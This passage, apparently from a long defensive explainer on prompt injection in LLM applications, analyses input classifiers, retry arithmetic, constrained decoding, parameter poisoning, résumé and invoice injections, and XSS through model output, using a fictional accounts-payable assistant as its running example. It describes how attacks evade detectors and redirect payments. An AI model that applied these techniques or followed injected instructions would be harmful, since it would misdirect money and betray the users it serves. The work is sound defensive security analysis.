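| Protect AI's text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

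The text classifier did better only because nobody had designed the suffix to evade it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attack designed to evade a later version of Protect AI's classifier succeeded in 90% of scenarios with Gemini.

An outsider can't run this attack directly on a commercial model whose weights are secret, so 0.48 may be too pessimistic for an application built on one. It may also be too optimistic in general, since it comes from a single attack method. Wen and colleagues describe the detector as a complementary signal, not a standalone defence.

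It is also unclear how well the approach carries over to agents. On two agent benchmarks, a classifier reading activations perfectly distinguished tool results containing an injection from otherwise identical results without one. Predicting whether the agent would obey the injection was much harder, with an AUROC of 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent decides this over many generated steps, so no single position in the text reveals the outcome.

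### Detectors in a commercial system

Anthropic already uses detectors of this kind in most of its agent products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, compares the model's resistance to indirect injection with and without such safeguards. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Setting and measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
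| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, single attempt | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Coding, at least one success in 200 attempts | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, single attempt | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Browser, at least one success in 10 attempts | 62.8% | 3.9% |

In coding, the safeguards cut the attack success rate by 70% for a single attempt but by only about a third over 200 attempts. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, they made no statistically significant difference over 200 attempts. That test has only 14 cases, and the apparent increase in successful attacks comes from one case in which one of the 200 attempts got through.

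The browser result is much better than any result in Nasr and colleagues' tests of detectors. One likely reason is that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 by replaying browser attacks that professional attackers had developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that the replayed attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. Nasr and colleagues' search, by contrast, tuned its texts to the detector being tested.

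Better safeguards can still help against an attacker who gets many tries. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The old safeguards barely lowered the success rate, so the choice of detector matters a good deal.

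### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. An attacker would need about 693 attempts for an even chance. As long as the probability stays small, it is roughly *p* times *k*, so ten times as many attempts give nearly ten times the chance of success.

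Anthropic's post on containing Claude reports measured figures close to those in this example. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security testing firm, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts. These figures measure the model's own resistance to injection rather than the detection rate of a separate input classifier, but repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success in both cases.

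Anthropic's post describes these as 100 "adaptive attempts", which is misleading. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card, Gray Swan drew the attacks from an existing pool and chose ones that had worked on several models. People had refined them against various models, but nobody adjusted them to Opus 4.7 during the test. The card gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, across 19 scenarios, as 6.0% with extended reasoning and 4.8% without. Citing Nasr and colleagues, Anthropic also warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It adds that its latest models have largely saturated this benchmark.

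The same comparison is possible for other models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an earlier set of Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer ones from July 2026. The rows come from different tests, so only the last two columns within a row are comparable:

| Model | Single attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
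| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 1.9% of the time in one of 19 scenarios and never in the other 18, for an average of 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 85% chance of success in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, which averages 4.5%. For Opus 4.7, rounding could also explain the gap. If "roughly 0.1%" were really 0.05%, the formula would predict 4.9%.

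The lower figures are little reassurance to a company, because its own application may be the weak scenario, where the risk is 85% rather than 4.5%. The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failure. Nasr and colleagues' search learned from every failure, and it needed a median of 13 queries to break Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defence in place.

Newer models have clearly improved. Fewer attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 15 attempts than against GPT 5.6 Sol in one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agents in 129 scenarios. This is less of an advance than it sounds, because no attack had succeeded against Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments either, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. If both tests used the same attacks, the newer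 result shows continued resistance to known attacks.

Schneier on Security concludes that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter objected that the paper offered as proof concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and that a future architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the proof, but it doesn't help anyone building on today's models.

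### Is 95% good enough?

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. He argues that 95% is a failing grade in web application security. Developers don't accept a fix for SQL injection that works 95% of the time, because attackers will look for the cases it misses.

If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. These figures overstate the protection the classifier gives, because its misses aren't random, and an attacker who finds one text that passes can use it again. However, the text must also work on the main model.

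A defence can still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. Many attackers will give up or move on to an easier target, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop opportunistic ones. Their figures give some idea of the added effort. With Gemini, the detectors raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to between 21 and 46. With GPT-5 Mini, the median went from 58 to between 45 and 82, so one detector produced no increase.

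Whether needing forty-six attempts hinders an attacker depends on where the attempts take place. If one supplier sends forty-six strange emails, someone ought to notice, and the accounts department can block the sender long before the last one. But nobody will notice forty-six queries to a copy of the detector on the attacker's own computer. Forcing attackers to make more attempts therefore works best when they have to practise on the real system and somebody is watching the blocked messages.

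As Willison says, a 95% detection rate can't serve as a security boundary, though the reply is right that the same classifier may still prevent more losses than it costs to run. A company makes a mistake when it lets the assistant pay new accounts unattended because the classifier "catches 95%". That figure describes the attacks in a particular test set, and someone trying to redirect a payment can write a different attack.

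## How structured output works and what it guarantees

An input classifier can stop only the attacks it recognises, but a structured output limits what the model can return even when an attack goes unrecognised, so rewording the attack doesn't get around the limit. The protection depends on how the application enforces the format and what the format still permits.

### Asking, checking and enforcing

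The simplest method is to describe the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it, but nothing enforces the request. The model may add an explanation, misspell a field name or write the amount in words. If an email contains a request for a different format, the model may follow that instead of the developer's instruction.

Developers can also let the model write freely and check the result afterwards. A validator, an ordinary program, parses the text and compares it with the schema. If the text fails, the application can reject it or return the error to the model and ask again. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested this approach on nine LLMs. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed (28%), many of them because the text wasn't valid JSON. Asking again usually helps, but one GPT-4o mini run used up its retries even though every error message specified the pattern the answer had to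 match.

Constrained decoding enforces the format during generation. *Building Safer AI Agents with Structured Outputs*, a guide from the security company Snyk, warns that some software frameworks offer structured output but only paste the schema into the prompt. Developers can check for this by inspecting the requests their application sends. If the schema appears only in the message text, it is not being enforced.

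Checking output after generation can handle more schemas than constraining it during generation. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* compared the two approaches on 9,558 real schemas and found that validation with error feedback handled 95% of them, while popular constrained decoding tools handled as few as 50%. The feedback typically added one to three seconds per schema, which would hardly matter to an accounts department. For security, either approach is sufficient if a program applies the schema and rejects any output that breaks it.

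### The rule for each token

At every step, an LLM computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary and picks a token. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained decoding as a loop around this step. The engine (the software that applies the schema) updates its record of the text so far, works out which tokens the schema allows next and removes the rest. The model picks from the remaining tokens, and the loop repeats until it picks the token that ends the output.

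A token may come next if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token. Write *A* for the set of such tokens and *p*(*v*) for the model's probability of token *v*. The engine replaces *p*(*v*) with:

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (the sum of *p*(*u*) over all tokens *u* in *A*) if *v* is in *A*

*q*(*v*) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the accounts assistant is about to fill in its action field, and each action is a single token. The model gives "approve" a probability of 40%, "pay" 30%, "ask" 18% and "hold" 12%. The schema doesn't list "approve", so the engine sets its probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.6. "Pay" now has 50%, "ask" 30% and "hold" 20%.

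Keeping track of JSON structure is harder with real tokens because they don't line up with the parts of a JSON text. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of a token made of two closing braces. The first brace closes an inner object. The second may close the outer object only if the model has already written all of the outer object's required fields, so the engine has to remember which objects are open and which fields are complete. If an object has *k* required fields that may come in any order, a finite-state machine (a fixed table of states and transitions) needs at least 2^*k* states to check it, which is 16 for four fields and over a billion for 30.

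Some engines avoid this growth by fixing the order of the fields, which rules out outputs that the schema allows. Cao and colleagues found that allowing any order raised the accuracy of one diffusion language model, a type that fills in several tokens at once, from 37% to 82% on a tool-calling benchmark.

Enforcing a schema now takes little computing time. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured two engines, XGrammar and Outlines, on five small models. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed generation by less than 4% on four of the models. Outlines took two to five seconds on average to prepare a schema, but an application that reuses the same schema needs to prepare it only once.

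### What the guarantee covers

If the engine implements the schema exactly and the model finishes its output, the output matches the schema. A reply cut off halfway by a length limit is still invalid. The guarantee covers field names, types and permitted values. The engine doesn't check the output against the email, the company's records or what the employee wanted.

Chavan scored validity and content separately on 14 tasks. Without enforcement, 79% to 100% of each model's outputs were valid, and with either engine all were. The content improved too, because some wrong answers were only formatting mistakes. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and with enforcement they wrote the correct numbers.

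Other mistakes remained. One task required two function calls, a search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. Another model made both calls, but its email body contained only the numbers 1 to 5 with nothing after them. It received full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

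*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives similar examples in which every output satisfied the schema, but the model picked the wrong value from a permitted list or left out optional fields that it needed. These errors were accidental, but an attacker can try to cause the same kind of error by getting a value of their choice into a valid field.

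### Whether enforcement makes answers worse

Removing tokens can also lead a model to an answer it wouldn't otherwise have given. Geng and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which a model would otherwise write "89,000", but the format forbids commas. After writing "89", the model can't add the comma, so it continues with zeros and ends up with "890000". In the accounts assistant, that would be valid output, but the payment would be ten times the invoice.

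Evidence is mixed on how often enforcement lowers accuracy. Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks with four engines. None scored below the unconstrained model, and the best gained between three and four percentage points on each task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B and about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, though the last figure is very noisy. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points.

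The format may explain some of the disagreement over Llama. Geng and colleagues put a field for reasoning before the field for the answer, so the model could still work through the problem. The loss of accuracy varies too much between models for a developer to assume it is small. The accounts department could run a few hundred old invoices through its own model with enforcement on and off, and compare the amounts and account numbers.

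### Gaps between the schema and the engine

An engine can also fail to enforce the schema it receives. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and ran most of them through several engines in early 2025. They recorded the share of schemas that each engine accepted, and the share for which the resulting output was actually valid:

| Engine | Function calls: accepted / valid | 30–100 fields: accepted / valid | 100–500 fields: accepted / valid |
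| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (model alone) | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of the complex schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted. XGrammar accepted many more but often failed to produce valid output for them. OpenAI's row uses a different model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the rest.

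Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks valid output and under-constrained if it allows invalid output. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features, XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Under-constraint is the more serious fault for security because the developer gets an error message when the engine refuses a schema, but no warning when it ignores a rule.

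More recent tests still find this. Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, checked which tokens three engines allowed on 5,047 of the same schemas:

| Engine | Schemas refused | Tokens wrongly allowed | Tokens wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |

Picard works for .txt, the company that makes dotjson. The zeros leave out about 3.4 million disagreements that .txt classified as deliberate departures from the standard, though it made similar allowances for the other two engines. The counts can't be turned into failure rates, because one missing rule can admit many tokens at a single position. But the result for XGrammar agrees with Geng and colleagues' earlier finding that XGrammar refuses few schemas and leaves some of their rules unenforced.

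In two other 2026 tests, structured-output engines failed to fully enforce some schemas. *STAGE* (2026) found that XGrammar couldn't compile 53 of 851 schemas. On the rest, XGrammar raised the share of valid outputs from Qwen3-4B from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. *GRID* (2026) describes an engine that deliberately ignores constraints on values, following what it calls XGrammar's default convention. On a sample of 315 schemas, the engine refused 79, and all 68 cases where it accepted invalid JSON came from the ignored constraints.

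According to *ExtractBench* (2026), each commercial provider's structured mode supports only a subset of JSON Schema. With a 369-field schema for company financial filings, none of the outputs were valid.

The accounts assistant has only four fields, so it should avoid most of these problems. But its schema limits the note to 200 characters, and the developer may want to add a maximum amount. They should either test whether the engine enforces such limits or also run a validator on the finished output. A validator adds almost no overhead, but the payment software must parse the text the same way the validator does.

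### A value for being unsure

If a schema has no option for "uncertain", the model has to give another answer even when "uncertain" is the right one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90% to "ask", 8% to "pay" and 2% to "hold". If the developer listed only "pay" and "hold", the engine removes "ask" and the probability of "pay" rises to 80%. If the engine then picks "pay", the application receives no sign that "ask" was originally far more likely.

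Required fields create the same problem. As Snyk notes, generation can't finish until the model has filled every required field. The accounts assistant's schema requires an account number even when the action is "ask", so if an email doesn't contain one, the model still has to write something in the right format. The developer could allow an empty value for the account and the amount, or define a separate format for each action.

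*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) gives an example from a system that detects phishing sites. The system's prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if it lacks evidence, but the verdict field is a Boolean, which can only be true or false. The model could express doubt in a risk score from 0 to 10 or in a written explanation, but software that reads only the verdict would miss it.

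The output value that means the model is unsure must also trigger a safe action. If "ask" sends the email to a clerk, an attacker who forces that answer wastes the clerk's time but moves no money.

### The attacks that a schema removes

If the application really does enforce its schema, an attacker can no longer obtain:

- **Malformed output.** The attacker can't break the payment software by making the model reply in another format.
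- **Undeclared fields, if the schema forbids them.** JSON Schema allows extra fields by default, so the developer has to forbid them explicitly.
- **Unlisted actions.** The assistant can return "pay", "hold" or "ask", so no email can make it return "delete supplier".
- **Free text where the schema has none.** If the developer removes the note, the model has nowhere to write a message.

Snyk describes an attack in which injected text asks for JSON with extra fields for the system prompt and secret keys, and the model may comply if only the prompt describes the schema. The attack fails if the application enforces its own schema and forbids extra fields, because those fields can't appear in an accepted output.

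Injected instructions can succeed even when the output fits the schema, so Snyk goes too far when it claims that "injected instructions fail because they don't fit the structure." Its example is an application that sorts customer feedback by sentiment, category and confidence. Snyk thinks the worst outcome is that the application labels the attack as negative spam, but the schema also permits a positive label, which an attacker might want. The category field accepts any string, so it could also hold a leaked system prompt. Later in its guide, Snyk acknowledges that incorrect output can still satisfy a schema.

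These protections also depend on who writes the schema. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) shows that an untrusted party who controls the schema can steer what the model generates, so applications should accept schemas only from trusted sources.

### Output validation in a phishing detector

Koide and colleagues tested a defence that includes output validation. They made 2,000 imitation login pages containing injected text and asked four models whether each page was phishing. The correct answer was always "true", and they counted an attack as successful if the model returned anything else, including a refusal or malformed output.

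Some injections targeted the output format with instructions to use a different data format, change field names or replace the Boolean with a word. In several successful attacks, the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing, but the output was too corrupted for software to use.

The InjectDefuser defence has three parts. Its prompt marks the page as untrusted, an optional lookup supplies the real web domains of well-known brands, and a validator checks the output for missing or unexpected fields, wrong types and forbidden values. The validator can repair small errors and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation.

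| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The last column measures all three parts together, so it doesn't show the validator's own contribution. That contribution may be small, because this scoring counts a rejected malformed answer as a success for the attacker. Validation alone could therefore lower the rate only by repairing answers.

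The most effective attacks claimed that the page was legitimate, for example as part of a training exercise, and didn't interfere with the format. With the minimal prompt, this worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. When such an attack works, the model returns a well-formed "false", which any validator will accept.

Rejecting malformed output is still worthwhile if the application handles the rejection safely. A phishing filter that lets a page through when it has no verdict gives the attacker what they want. The accounts assistant can send the email to a clerk when its output is rejected, which delays the payment but doesn't misdirect it.

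### Structured text going into the model

The format of the data entering a model can also affect attacks. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces for agents and planted instructions in the data that the agents' tools returned. In the same tests, attacks succeeded substantially more often when the tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML, another notation for named fields. The researchers suggest that the explicit syntax helps the model treat the injected text as data.

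This result is about the model's input and is not evidence about schemas that constrain its output. Mou and colleagues also used fixed attack templates, which nobody adapted to the format. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the effect may not hold against a more determined attacker. Unlike a SQL parser, a language model has no fixed grammar that would make it respect delimiters.

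Passing supplier emails to the assistant as JSON therefore seems reasonable, but the body of each email will still be one long text field that the supplier wrote. The JSON format could also lead an input classifier to raise more false alarms, as it did in Shire and Kim's tests.

### How much the attacker can still choose

The room that a schema leaves is measurable. If a field has *N* possible values, it can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. For the accounts assistant, assume an 18-digit account number, an amount below one million specified to the penny, and a 200-character note that uses the 95 printable symbols on an English keyboard:

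| Field | Possible values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| action | 3 | 1.6 |
| account | 10^18 | 60 |
| amount | 10^8 | 27 |
| note | 95^200 | 1,314 |

The note accounts for about 94% of the total bits. Removing it would leave only 88 bits, but the bank-change attack would work as before, because it needs only "pay", an account number and an amount.

The harm depends on what people and software do with a value, which the number of bits doesn't measure. Changing "hold" to "pay" uses at most 1.6 bits and could cost the company the full amount of the invoice. In Koide and colleagues' phishing detector, a single bit decides whether the attacker succeeds. A 1,314-bit note does no harm if no person or program reads it. If the application shows the note to the person who approves payments, the attacker could use it to claim falsely that somebody has phoned the supplier. If another model reads the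 note, it could contain a further injection.

The number of bits is more useful for assessing leaks. Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to reveal another supplier's 18-digit account number and can see only which action it chose. Each email reveals at most 1.6 bits, so the attacker needs at least 38 emails. If the attacker could also see the note, one email could reveal the whole number. Shortening or removing the note limits how fast data can leak, but doesn't prevent a misdirected payment.

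The developer could prevent that payment by making the model choose from the accounts already on file. The attacker's new account isn't on that list, so the bank-change email can't produce a payment to it, although the model could still choose the wrong supplier. With 500 accounts on file, the field would also carry about 9 bits instead of 60, but the protection comes from leaving out the attacker's account. If a list of the same size included that account, the field would still carry about 9 bits and the payment would go through.

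## Well-formed output with wrong or attacker-chosen content

Valid output can harm the accounts department in three ways. The model can pick the wrong permitted value, such as "pay" instead of "hold". It can fill an open field, such as the account number, with a value the attacker supplied. It can write text that a later program, such as a database or a web browser, treats as code.

### The wrong choice among permitted values

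Models choose wrongly even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 restaurant orders with known correct answers. The model had to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe, and list the items. With the schema enforced, every output was valid, but many were wrong:

| Model | Correct in every detail | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
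| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0% | 41.7% |

The last column is a better measure of harm because the middle one includes errors as minor as a missing default size. In one harmful case, a customer who had ruled out dairy asked for cheese sauce on their fries, and Qwen accepted the order. The strongest model made no errors of this kind, which is encouraging, but the menu had only seven items and the customers were honest. The accounts assistant would make the same mistake if it output "pay" for an invoice that should be held under company policy.

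An attacker can push the model towards a particular choice. Akdemir and Levy tested this in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), using an application that compares résumés with an employer's criteria. For each criterion, the model returns a whole number from 0 (no evidence) to 4, and OpenAI's structured output enforces this format.

Akdemir and Levy work for the job site Indeed, where they had found real résumés with instructions to AI systems hidden in tiny white type. They prepared ten attack texts and inserted each one, repeated three times, into the résumés. They tested every combination of the ten texts, five OpenAI models, 12 prompt arrangements and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria in total. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the share of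 0 labels by a statistically significant amount.

By that measure, 317 of the 1,200 attacks (26%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.8% on o4-mini, 9.6% on gpt-4.1, 20.8% on o3-mini, 48.7% on gpt-4.1-nano and 52.1% on gpt-4.1-mini. A false claim that the chief executive had vetted the applicant worked in 47% of experiments, while an appeal to the applicant's charity work worked in 8%. These are shares of experiments rather than résumés, and an attack that changed only a few labels counts as a failure, although changing a few labels may be enough to help one applicant.

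In the worst prompt arrangements, 27 of 50 attacks succeeded, compared with two in the best, both on gpt-4.1-nano. The best arrangement marked the résumé as untrusted and told the model that the applicant was trying to manipulate it, whether or not this was true. Akdemir and Levy left the effect of this prompt on label quality for later work. They also used fixed attack texts, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who adapted the text would succeed more often.

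One of the two output formats had an extra true-or-false field for whether the résumé contained an attack. Attacks succeeded in 22.5% of experiments with this field and 30.3% without it, even though the success measure ignored what the model entered there. Having to fill in the field may have made the model less likely to follow the attack.

An attacker can sometimes succeed with descriptive text instead of an instruction. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two by inserting them into résumés of equal quality. On DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive text succeeded 86.2% of the time and instructions 85.4%. On GPT-4o-mini, descriptive text succeeded 7.4% of the time and instructions 59.7%, so the effect of descriptive text depends heavily on the model.

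Real job applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly hide plain data rather than instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés and found deliberately hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction, only material such as lists of skills. Some passages date from 2019, so the applicants who wrote them were probably trying to fool keyword searches rather than LLMs.

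The PromptGuard classifier caught 5% of the 100 résumés with hidden text in a test set of 10,000. The hidden text listed skills, as ordinary résumés do, so its wording gave the classifier little to detect.

### An attacker's value in an open field

The bank-change email likewise supplies the kind of fact the application is meant to extract. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning, where the agent uses the tool the user intended but with an argument the attacker chose. In the running example, that argument is the account, and everything else is correct.

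Wang and colleagues extended AgentDojo to build FactAuthBench, a test suite of 144 paired cases in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. The agent performs each task once in clean conditions and once with attacker-controlled content in something it reads, such as an email, a review or a transaction note. The attacker can't change the user's request, the system prompt, the tools or protected records. An attack succeeds only if the application runs a tool call containing the attacker's value.

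The attack success rates without a defence and with two prompt-based defences were:

| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.06% | 57.64% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 72.22% | 52.08% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 69.44% | 59.72% |

Without a defence, Qwen completed 90.28% of the tasks in clean conditions but only 3.47% under attack. Spotlighting's slightly worse result on GPT-4o comes from three extra successful attacks among 144 cases, so it isn't evidence that the defence did harm.

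MELON, which compares the agent's tool calls with those it makes without the user's request, left the rate on Qwen at 79.17%. It is probably a poor fit for this attack because the user did ask for the action. AuthorityFlow and CaMeL control which sources may influence an action, and they brought the rate below 10% on both models.

FactAuthBench's baselines didn't include an input classifier, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of these attacks one would catch. PromptGuard's result on résumés suggests that a classifier would miss many attacks that contain no instruction, but résumés differ from emails and transaction notes.

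*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested whether a model would copy an attacker's argument from a tool's output into its own tool call, using six tools that included email, calendar and file access. The model used the attacker's argument in 88.2% of cases, and 98.1% of its outputs were valid JSON. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations to resist the attack, it used the attacker's argument in only 12.4% of cases, and 97.6% of its outputs were valid JSON. A developer who monitored only validity would have seen almost no difference.

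*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a hypothetical attack similar to the bank-change email in the running example. Hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's, and the company's software uses the assistant's structured output to schedule the payment. The bank-change email doesn't need hidden text.

### Text that a later program treats as code

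The note field creates a different risk. Suppose a clerk in the accounts department approves payments on a web page that inserts each payment's note as raw HTML. An attacker can try to get a script into the note. The clerk's browser would then run the script with the clerk's login, and the script might approve the payment. The schema accepts the note because it is text of fewer than 200 characters, but that is enough room for code that loads a longer script from another site.

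This attack is called cross-site scripting. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers this and other failures in which an application passes model output to another component without sufficiently validating and sanitizing it. The category is still in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually doesn't create such a flaw. The approval page would be just as unsafe if a person typed the script into the note. But the model gives attackers a new way to reach the flaw, and it can change their text before it reaches the page. In an attack on DeepSeek's chat interface, the attacker had the model decode an encoded script, which the page then ran. A filter that searched the attacker's message for a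 recognisable script would not have found one.

One risk to databases arises when the application inserts the model's note into a query that the developer wrote, because the note can contain database commands. A parameterised query fixes this.

Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the query itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier study of a chatbot that turned questions into SQL and could read and change every table in its database. An outsider could ask for private data in plain language, and the model would write a valid query to fetch it. Limiting what the chatbot's database account can access protects better, an option that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also discusses. The accounts assistant would face this problem if the developer let it look up suppliers by writing SQL.

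### Checking what a value means

A semantic check tests whether a well-formed value is correct. To compare such checks, suppose a supplier has agreed to do a job for £4,900. In one attack, the bank-change email asks the company to pay the £4,900 to a new account. In the other, the supplier dishonestly bills £5,400, payable to its usual account.

The application can reject amounts below zero or above a limit, such as £10,000. This catches a misplaced decimal point that turns £4,900 into £490,000, but it misses both attacks. Some account number formats include check digits, calculated from the other digits, which catch most typing errors, but the attacker's account is genuine, so its check digits will be correct.

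**Relations between fields.** If the action is "pay", the account and amount must not be empty. If the assistant also extracted the invoice's individual charges, the application could check that they add up to the total. These checks find reading errors and careless forgeries. But the attacker writes the whole invoice, so they can make its figures agree.

The application can check whether the proposed account is in the company's supplier file. The new account isn't there, so the application can hold the payment. The inflated invoice passes this check because it uses an account on file.

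*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack that this kind of check should stop. In the example, a fictional travel agent has a booking tool that requires a payment reference. The attacker plants a fake payment result in the conversation so that the agent will book a flight nobody has paid for. Amit, a researcher at the security company Akamai, recommends that the software behind the booking tool look up the reference in the database instead of trusting the agent.

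Checking only that a value exists is a weak test, though. A real reference from an earlier, cheaper trip would also be in the database, so the software should confirm that the payment was for this booking. Similarly, an account on file may belong to a different supplier.

The application should therefore check the output against independent records, comparing the proposed account with the one on file for this supplier and the amount with the purchase order. The assistant's four fields don't identify the supplier or the order, so the developer would have to add a reference number. An attacker can quote a genuine order number, but the proposed account still won't match the one on file for that order's supplier.

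The company needs to control who can change its records as well as check payments against them. If another part of the system updates the supplier file from incoming emails, an attacker can send one message to change the file and another with an invoice that matches it. All 155 test cases in *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combine a harmless user request with an attack in supporting material, such as policy notes, reference collections or the agent's stored memory.

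A program should also make the comparison. In the phishing detector that Koide and colleagues tested, the model itself had to weigh the page's claims against the list of real brand domains. If a program compares two account numbers, no text in the email can make it treat different numbers as a match.

**Safe encoding for the receiving program.** Each receiving program needs its own encoding, since text that is safe in a database can be unsafe on a web page. The approval page should convert characters that have special meaning in HTML so that the browser displays them as text. The database should receive the note as a parameter. Encoding doesn't test whether the note is true, and it can't prevent either payment attack.

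The results for the two payment attacks are:

| Check | New account, £4,900 | Usual account, £5,400 instead of £4,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount is between £0 and £10,000 | Misses | Misses |
| Fields and totals are consistent | Misses | Misses |
| Account is in the supplier file | Catches | Misses |
| Account matches this supplier's record | Catches | Misses |
| Amount matches the purchase order | Misses | Catches |
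| Note is safely encoded | Misses | Misses |

When a check fails, Li recommends asking for clarification instead of repairing safety-critical fields automatically. The accounts assistant could replace the new account with the one on file, but a supplier that really had moved banks might then go unpaid. Holding the payment until somebody phones the supplier avoids paying the wrong account in either case.

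### An inflated amount with no order to compare

Many invoices have no agreed price. Bills for electricity, repairs or hourly work vary from month to month, so the company can only compare them with past bills. Suppose a supplier's past invoices average £4,900 with a standard deviation of £400, and the application holds anything more than three standard deviations above the average. The threshold is then:

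£4,900 + 3 × £400 = £6,100

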